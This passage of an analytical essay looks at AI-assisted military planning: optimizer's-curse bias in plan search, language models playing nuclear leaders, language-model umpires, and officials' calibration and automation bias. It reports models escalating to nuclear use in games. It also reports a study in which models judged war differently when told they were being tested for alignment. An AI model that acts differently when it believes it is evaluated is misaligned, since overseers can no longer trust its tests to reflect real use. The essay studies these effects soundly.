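where *m(N)* is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.87 for 20 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The best-looking plan of 20 will therefore show about 69% on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 82%. Its true chance is still 50%. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

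An error of 10 points is not unusually large. If a plan has a 50% chance of succeeding in a simulation, estimating that chance from 25 runs gives a standard error of 10 points, not counting any error from mistakes in the simulation's rules.

Real plans differ in quality, so a search also finds better ones. In the last two columns below, the plans' true chances of success vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the estimates again miss by 10 points.

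| Plans searched | Best estimate if all plans are equal | Best estimate if plans vary | That plan's true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 69% | 76% | 63% |
| 300 | 79% | 91% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 96% | 73% |

The row for 300 matches the number of solutions per problem in the second DASH experiment. Searching is worthwhile in this example because it raises the chosen plan's true chance of success from 50% to 73%, but it also increases the overstatement of that chance from zero to 23 percentage points.

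The overstatement does no harm if the commander has to carry out one of the thousand plans, because the top plan is still the best choice. It matters when the commander compares the plan with an option outside the search, such as waiting or negotiating, or decides how large a reserve to keep. A commander who would attack only with a 90% chance of success would accept the plan at 96% but reject it at 73%.

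#### Calibration on the right plans

Calibrated forecasts avoid this error if the calibration applies to the plans the software is searching. In the example with varied plans, half of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences and half from error. The correct forecast is therefore only half as far from 50% as the raw estimate is. In general, if true chances vary with standard deviation *τ* around an average *μ*, and *x* is the raw estimate, the corrected forecast is

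μ + (x − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This correction lowers the raw 96% to 73%, which is right on average. Choosing the plan with the highest forecast no longer creates a bias, because the correction already accounts for the upward errors that very high estimates usually contain. If all the plans are equally good, *τ* is zero and every plan gets a forecast of 50%.

Calibration measured on other plans gives no such protection. Imagine that developers calibrate a model on plans by human staffs, whose chances of success vary by 20 points. Under the formula, they keep 80% of each estimate's distance from the average. They then apply the model to 1,000 machine-generated plans whose chances vary by only 5 points, for which they should keep only 20%. The best-looking plan will get a forecast of about 79%, although its true chance is about 57%. The developers could still truthfully report that the model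 was well calibrated on the plans they tested.

The software may also find plans that exploit a mistake in the simulation. In Millennium Challenge, a fault in the simulation stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A program searching for the best Red plan would soon have favoured those missiles. More runs would not have revealed the fault. A separately built simulation might have, unless it had inherited the same assumption.

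Searching enemy responses moves the score in the opposite direction. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 50 invented scenarios. They kept Blue's plan fixed and let Red choose the best-scoring of several random plans.

| Red plans considered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's advantage (0.5 is even) | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.479 |

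Blue's win rate in a simple combat model fell from 92% to 82% when Red had eight plans instead of one, even though Blue's plan had not changed. A system that searches 1,000 friendly plans but tests each against a single enemy response will therefore tend to produce forecasts that are too high, because both the large search and the single response bias the results toward Blue. The benchmark probably understates the danger from a clever enemy because it scores each side's plan separately and subtracts one score from the other, so Red gets no extra credit for finding the particular weakness in Blue's plan.

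Choosing the supplier with the best test score also tends to overstate how good its tool is. If 90% of each of five tools' plans were viable and a test measured each tool with an error of 5 points, the best would score about 96% on average. The 97% in DASH 3 could include some luck, and testing the winning tool again on new problems would show how much.

### Language models as commanders

A physics simulation can't determine whether an enemy government will fight on, surrender or use nuclear weapons, so developers have tried using language models for this. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear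 war. The two sides moved at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because random accidents built into the game made its chosen actions more extreme. Gemini selected full nuclear war once without such an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

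In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios could explain part of the change.

The models often forecast their opponents' behaviour fairly accurately, but they could fail when an error mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for many turns. On the last turn, Gemini cited that record and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. Gemini had based its forecast on turns when GPT-5.2 still had time left, and these were a poor guide to the final turn. A forecast of an enemy based on years of peacetime behaviour could fail in the same way.

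#### Whose behaviour do the games predict?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie object to calling such experiments war games. They argue that a war game is a way to study human judgment, and that games between language models provide data only on language models. They are not surprised that the models escalate. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Training data drawn from these texts contains much less about how leaders privately hold back or accept defeat.

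League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest another cause of escalation. In their game, models playing two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, even after one side gained new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the different goals may not be the only reason their results differ from Payne's. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model may need a reason to escalate, and its training text may then influence how it does so.

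Panda and Reddie's objection is strong when a commander wants to know what a human enemy will do. If AI players start a nuclear war in 95 of 100 games, the real chance could still be 1% or 50%, and running more games would not make the estimate more accurate. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), supports this caution. It compared national security experts with simulated players in a crisis over Taiwan. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that models have no grudges against the person running the game and don't forget things as people do.

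The objection is weaker when AI systems advise real commanders. League and Dawson argue that such systems belong in war games because they will be part of real decisions. A defence ministry would then want to know whether its AI adviser recommends nuclear strikes near a deadline, regardless of what a human would do. Panda and Reddie would themselves use language models to write scenarios, suggest how the enemy might respond to human players and analyse the notes afterwards.

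#### One sentence changes the judgment

Even a good study of an AI adviser may not show how it will behave in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a leader deciding whether to start a war. Each model received analysts' forecasts, such as a high or low probability of success and many or few civilian victims, and rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin ran all 32 combinations of forecasts ten times, then repeated the experiment with one added sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

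That sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. It also changed how much each forecast influenced the answer. The table shows each forecast's influence in standard deviations of the models' scores.

| Forecast | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
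| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The probability of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when the sentence was added, civilian victims had the most influence on 12. This was mainly because the influence of the probability of success fell, since the small increase for civilian victims could be due to chance.

An army that tests an AI adviser with an obvious safety exam could therefore approve a model that follows a different rule at headquarters. To learn how much the model relies on a 70% forecast, a commander needs tests that look like ordinary work. The result doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. Chupilkin also notes that the forecasts were only "high" or "low", so the study can't show how differently the models would treat 70% and 90%.

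### Language models as umpires

Language models can also adjudicate wargames. A few US Army War College seminars tried this in the 2026 academic year because adjudicating by strict rules had been slow, according to the college's journal, War Room (2026). A language model can rule on almost any move in seconds, even one the rules don't cover, but it may rule differently on the same move the next time.

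*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 378 player actions from nine games about an AI security incident. For each action, the player stated the odds of success, the umpire converted them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls and changed only the method of setting the target. A roll of 11, for example, succeeds with a target of 10 but fails with a target of 12.

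| Method | Outcomes that changed when the same AI ruled again |
|---|---|
| AI adjusts a number from the rulebook | 3–6% |
| AI sets the number freely | 14–16% |

Switching the AI model from Opus 5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro changed more outcomes than asking the same model again, by about 3 percentage points, but nine games are too few to confirm the difference. The amount of freedom given to the umpire mattered more than the choice of model.

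Even a small chance that each ruling will change adds up over a game. If a game has 20 rulings and each has an independent 15% chance of changing on a second run, all 20 would stay the same only 4% of the time. With a 5% chance per ruling, all 20 would stay the same 36% of the time. Since one early ruling can affect every later move, two runs of the same plan could end very differently because of the umpire alone.

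Averages can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because 24 reversals in one direction were partly offset by 16 in the other. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and most of the AI umpires changed how often it appeared. The amount of disagreement on the panel did not indicate which rulings were likely to change.

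Epstein measured only consistency, and a rulebook that always overestimates the attacker is consistent but inaccurate. WarMatrix should give more repeatable results than a language model that adjudicates freely, because AFSIM calculates the engagements, but those results can still be wrong. War on the Rocks has also published an argument that algorithmic adjudication doesn't necessarily make war games more rigorous.

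### The demand for a safety case

*Position* (Matlin and Riedl, 2026) argues that no war game that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper is about open-ended strategic games, in which players can try anything. In these games, a language model may write both the players' moves and the results. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this use of language models.

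The paper names five failure modes. The examples below illustrate how each might arise in a military headquarters.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A general who has already chosen a plan presents a favourable AI game as the reason for it |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can find out why the AI umpire ruled that a landing failed |
| Role collapse | A model playing an enemy leader starts to reason like a helpful American analyst |
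| Escalation-through-adjudication | The umpire treats an ambiguous ship movement as an attack, and both sides respond to a war that neither started |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No AI player thinks of sending orders by courier and attacking with speedboats, as Van Riper did |

Plan generators can be used for decision laundering, a form of responsibility laundering, less visibly than a scripted war game can. Somebody has to tell the software what makes a plan good. In the benchmark by Vidra and colleagues, a plan's score is 0.5 times its effectiveness, minus 0.3 times its cost, minus 0.2 times its risk. If two plans both have a cost of 0.3, a bold plan with an effectiveness of 0.9 and a risk of 0.6 scores 0.24, while a cautious plan with an effectiveness of 0.7 and a risk of 0.2 scores 0.22. Changing the weights to 0.4 for effectiveness and 0.3 for risk puts the cautious plan ahead,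 0.13 to 0.09.

If the software shows a commander only the top three of 1,000 plans, the programmer who set the scoring weights has made much of the decision. Both can then deny responsibility for rejecting a cautious plan, since the commander never saw it and the programmer didn't make the final choice. To prevent this, a named officer should set the weights before the search, and the commander should be able to see which plans score highest under different weights.

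Matlin and Riedl also argue that ordinary benchmarks can't establish that such a system is safe. They would use open-ended games today to look for failures in AI agents that influence decisions, not to support the decisions themselves. The evidence on AI players and umpires supports their argument, since models changed their behaviour in response to a deadline or a single sentence, and a benchmark without these features would have missed the change. The argument applies less clearly to WarMatrix, where AFSIM determines the outcomes of engagements. It would apply more strongly if AI-generated courses of action began to influence real plans.

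#### Are simulations easier to audit than staffs?

Supporters of these systems can argue that the alternative is also untested. Officers who judge combat power by experience don't usually record their reasoning, and nobody can have the same officer judge the same information afresh to see whether the answer changes. The U.S. Air Force says WarMatrix makes adjudication repeatable and records decisions and evidence in ways that weren't previously possible at this scale. An auditor could change one assumption, such as the range of an enemy missile, and run the whole simulated battle again.

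This reply is strong where the system does keep such records. Epstein could measure how inconsistent the AI umpires were only because their rulings could be repeated with the same dice rolls. Vidra and colleagues found that changing a scenario's framing in their benchmark had no effect on the plans. They noticed because the software stored the scenario, the plans and the scores separately. A human staff that ignored part of its instructions might leave no such record. The official report on Millennium Challenge took about a decade to become public.

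But a log of what happened may not show why it happened. Chupilkin cites research in which language models' explanations left out cues that had affected their answers. A written reason from an AI umpire is therefore weaker evidence than a recorded calculation from AFSIM. A secret log also helps only the people who can read it. Matlin and Riedl's demand is compatible with the reply, because an auditable safety case would need good logs.

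A plan generator's log should include the plans it rejected. An auditor who sees only the chosen plan and its 96% forecast can't tell whether the software considered one plan or a thousand, or how much to lower the forecast. The Air Force could also have WarMatrix forecast the results of live exercises, seal the forecasts until the exercises end, and then score them. Exercises differ from wars, and organisers sometimes script them, but if WarMatrix couldn't predict even an unscripted exercise, commanders would have little reason to trust its forecast of a battle.

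## Experiments on how officials use probabilities and machine advice

Commanders in the historical cases received forecasts along with advice and news from the front, often amid rivalries, so it is hard to tell what effect a forecast alone had. Experimenters can give similar officials the same problem, change only the forecast or its wording, and compare the officials' choices.

### Numbers instead of words

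In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. The Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues. The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds.

Defenders of vague language worry that numbers look more scientific than they are and could make officials too willing to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. Most were US officers at about the rank of colonel. The officials read about proposed operations, then rated on seven-point scales their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

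In one scenario, Islamic State was holding three American aid workers. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, and that if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80%, which together imply a 52% chance of a successful rescue. Among 199 officials at one college, the numbers made officials more cautious. Average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

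The result was weaker at the other college, where 208 officials also judged a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Numbers reduced their support for the same version of the raid by 0.92 points. The average reduction across all the scenarios was only 0.10 points, which could be due to chance.

The numbers may have made officials more cautious by suggesting a higher risk than the words did, as well as by being more precise. The researchers converted words into numbers by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal steps, so "unlikely" became 35%. The hostage scenario used that word for the chance of wounding or killing civilians. An older review of how people interpret such words, which Friedman and colleagues cite, puts "unlikely" at 16%. Officials who read the word that way would have thought the raid much safer than those who saw 35%. The scenario displayed the seven words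 in order, which may have reduced the misunderstanding. Nobody carried out the raids, so the experiment can't show whether the extra caution was wise.

### When officials produce the numbers

The same 208 officials also estimated probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". Those who used percentages had Brier scores about 14% worse. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases.

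The size of the gap depends on how one translates the phrases into numbers, and another reasonable translation reduces it to 6%. The more accurate half of the officials showed no significant gap. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of it, so an army that wants numerical forecasts should find out who is good at making them before it relies on everyone's.

### How well calibrated are officials?

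An AI forecast has to be better than the human judgment it would replace. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Between 2015 and 2023, the officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the statements were about current facts, but about 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts. The officials were overconfident overall, and more so on the forecasts.

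| Probability the officials gave | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When officials said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but overconfidence worsened their scores by more than this knowledge improved them. For example, giving 90% to statements that are true 57% of the time produces an average score of 0.354, compared with 0.245 for giving them 57%.

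They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they had to judge. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. A staff asked for the chance that an attack will succeed may therefore be more optimistic than one asked for the chance that it will fail. A commander could check for this bias by putting the two questions to different officers.

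Officials who spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident scored better on average than those who had not, 0.274 compared with 0.291. They still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They also took the survey immediately after the reading, so the benefit may not last.

#### The Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found almost the opposite. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as follows:

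0.016 (reliability) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

Most of the small calibration error came from underconfidence. When these analysts gave an event a 75% chance, it happened more often than that.

Both results can be true because the two groups worked under different conditions. The officials answered a survey alone and without research, so it measured their intuition. A specialist wrote each Canadian forecast, usually consulted colleagues and had to defend it to a manager. Friedman suggests that this kind of review may correct officials' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

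The Canadian questions may also have been easier. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment*, a reply to the study, that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead and that more than half had perfect or nearly perfect scores of 0 or 0.01. The high uncertainty term of 0.240 doesn't show that the questions were hard. If half the questions in a test ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow and half ask whether it will fail to rise, the uncertainty term is 0.25, but anyone can get a perfect score. A follow-up to the Canadian study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason, since the analysts did as well on their reports' key judgments as they did overall, although key judgments can also be easy.

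Accuracy makes underconfidence more likely. As Mandel wrote in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, "It is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time." An analyst who always claims 90% certainty is slightly underconfident if right 94% of the time, but badly overconfident if right 57% of the time.

Mandel and Barnes could correct most of the analysts' error by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This reduced the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The same correction would make the surveyed officials' estimates much less accurate, because it would turn statements that were true 57% of the time into certainties. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

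The human benchmark for an AI battle forecast therefore depends on how much time the staff has. Staff who spend months planning an offensive could work more like the Canadian analysts, while a commander with ten minutes has to rely on intuition, so a calibrated AI forecast could help more there. But neither study tested conditional forecasts. About 15% of the judgments in the Canadian reports were conditional, but the analysts gave probabilities only to the unconditional ones.

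### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people reject a machine's advice even though they have good reason to think it is more reliable than their own judgment. Both can lead to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

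#### Nine thousand people and a few aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran an online experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

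Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Those with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI, while learning more helps them understand its limits.

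The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both of the study's knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer can also improve it. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Following advice less often can therefore reflect better judgment about when to follow it, rather than a general distrust of machines.

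The participants were also not very good at the task, averaging 53% correct in practice rounds without time pressure, barely better than chance. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow advice from a system that has undergone "extensive testing and training". But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the system described as well tested was no more accurate than the one described as untested.

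#### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
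|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but they can't separate these causes from others. The cadets answered three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. They were still less likely to follow the AI's errors after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

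The last row probably exaggerates how often people reject good advice. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so 44.4% of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. In many of these, the cadets had probably already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change. The published counts do not separate these rounds from those in which cadets were wrong and refused help.

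The overall rates of changing answers are better evidence of reluctance. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, it contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. The cadets changed their answer in 14% of rounds with advice, so they followed the adviser in at most 28% of disagreements. The matched public changed theirs in 23% of rounds, or at most 46% of disagreements. The cadets followed human analysts no more often than the AI, so their reluctance was not specific to algorithms.

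The cadets may therefore have seemed to resist bad advice partly because they resist advice in general. Training officers only to catch a machine's errors could make them worse at using it when it is right. CSET recommends that operators of AI tools in lethal operations pass an examination. That examination should include problems in which the tool is right and the officer's first answer is wrong.

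#### From aircraft to forecasts

A battle forecast would be harder for a commander to check than an aircraft's wings were for the cadets. No picture shows whether an attack has a 65% chance of success, and the attack's outcome wouldn't show it either. Good performance can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation research, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If an AI's forecasts were right for a year, its users might stop checking whether the enemy had changed its tactics.

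The experiments also tested only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice. They didn't test whether people fail to act because a system gives no warning. For example, staff in a headquarters could fail to look for an ambush because the AI's forecast doesn't mention one.

### When ten points should change a decision

Suppose an AI forecast raises the chance that an attack will take a bridge from 55% to 65%, while the expected losses stay the same. Let *V* be the value of taking the bridge, *L* the cost of the expected losses in the same units, and *p* the chance of success. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the attack is worthwhile when

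pV − L > 0, or p > L/V

The new forecast should change the decision only if *L*/*V* lies between 55% and 65%. The table gives the bridge a value of 100 points and compares the best choice with a rule under which headquarters approves any attack with at least a 60% chance of success.

| Cost of expected losses | Net value at 55% | Net value at 65% | Best choice | Choice under the 60% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
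| 40 | +15 | +25 | Attack at either forecast | Cancel at 55%, attack at 65% |
| 60 | −5 | +5 | Cancel at 55%, attack at 65% | Cancel at 55%, attack at 65% |
| 70 | −15 | −5 | Cancel at either forecast | Cancel at 55%, attack at 65% |

The rule gives the best choice only in the middle row. In the top row it stops a worthwhile attack at 55%, and in the bottom row it approves a bad one at 65%. The forecast alone decides every case, regardless of how much the bridge is worth or how much the losses matter. The rule also gives a staff that wants to attack a reason to raise a 58% forecast to 61%, much as a casualty cutoff tempts an analyst to lower an estimate.

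#### The option to wait

Now suppose the losses subtract 40 points and the commander can wait a day for scouts. They report either good ground, which means a 90% chance of success, or bad ground, which means 20%. After a good report, the attack is worth 90 − 40 = 50 points. After a bad one, it is worth 20 − 40 = −20, so the commander cancels it and gets zero.

If the current forecast is 55%, good and bad reports must be equally likely, because 90% and 20% average 55%. Waiting is then worth half of 50, or 25 points, minus the loss from the delay. Attacking now is worth 15, so the commander should wait if that loss is less than 10 points. If the forecast is 65%, the chance of a good report is about 64%, and waiting is worth about 32 points minus the loss from the delay. Attacking now is worth 25, so the commander should wait only if the loss is less than about 7 points.

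The better forecast therefore changes the decision only if delaying loses between about 7 and 10 points. If the enemy is rushing troops to the bridge, the commander should attack under either forecast. If a day's delay makes little difference, the commander should wait under either forecast, even though attacking immediately would be better than never attacking.

#### Applying it to real advice

*In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (KUNC, 2014) reports that before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected house at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". If Obama thought the raid worthwhile at any chance above 30%, the analysts' disagreement did not affect the decision, but it mattered a great deal if his threshold was 50%, because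 their estimates fell on either side of it.

Military advice often leaves out a plan's chance of success. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more troops to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". But even the best available plan may have too small a chance of success to justify carrying it out. Friedman and colleagues note that under US doctrine, planners had to find the actions with the highest chance of success but did not necessarily have to say how high that chance was.

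A calibrated forecast could help more by correcting an overconfident staff than by adding ten points to a good estimate. In the NATO survey, statements that officials rated at 80% were true only 55% of the time. If a staff is equally overconfident about its attacks, a commander who believes its 80% estimate will approve attacks whose losses count for 70 points and whose true value is −15. A forecast that lowered the estimate to 55% would change the decision on any plan that needed a chance of success between 55% and 80%.

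### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave commanders calibrated casualty forecasts and followed their decisions. The hostage scenario came closest, since it included a 50% chance that American soldiers would be wounded or killed. But it gave officials no estimate of the number of casualties and no record of the analysts' past accuracy, and the experiment ended when they marked a scale. In the aircraft experiments, researchers counted how often people made errors by following a machine, but nobody had to weigh a possible success against deaths. Kahn and colleagues call the evidence on how militaries use AI limited and would like to test sergeants and more experienced officers as well as cadets.

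In a direct test, researchers would give some staffs in a military exercise an AI forecast with a range of casualties and the model's past record, give others the forecast without the record, and give the rest no forecast. They would then record whether each staff attacked, waited or kept a larger reserve, and what losses it suffered. Friedman also suggests using war games for such research, but warns that it is hard to keep everything else the same and that researchers would need a very large number of judgments.

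If half the staffs would attack without a forecast and 60% would attack with one, researchers would need nearly 400 staffs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Military colleges can supply that many individual officers for a written exercise, but they are unlikely to have that many complete staffs.
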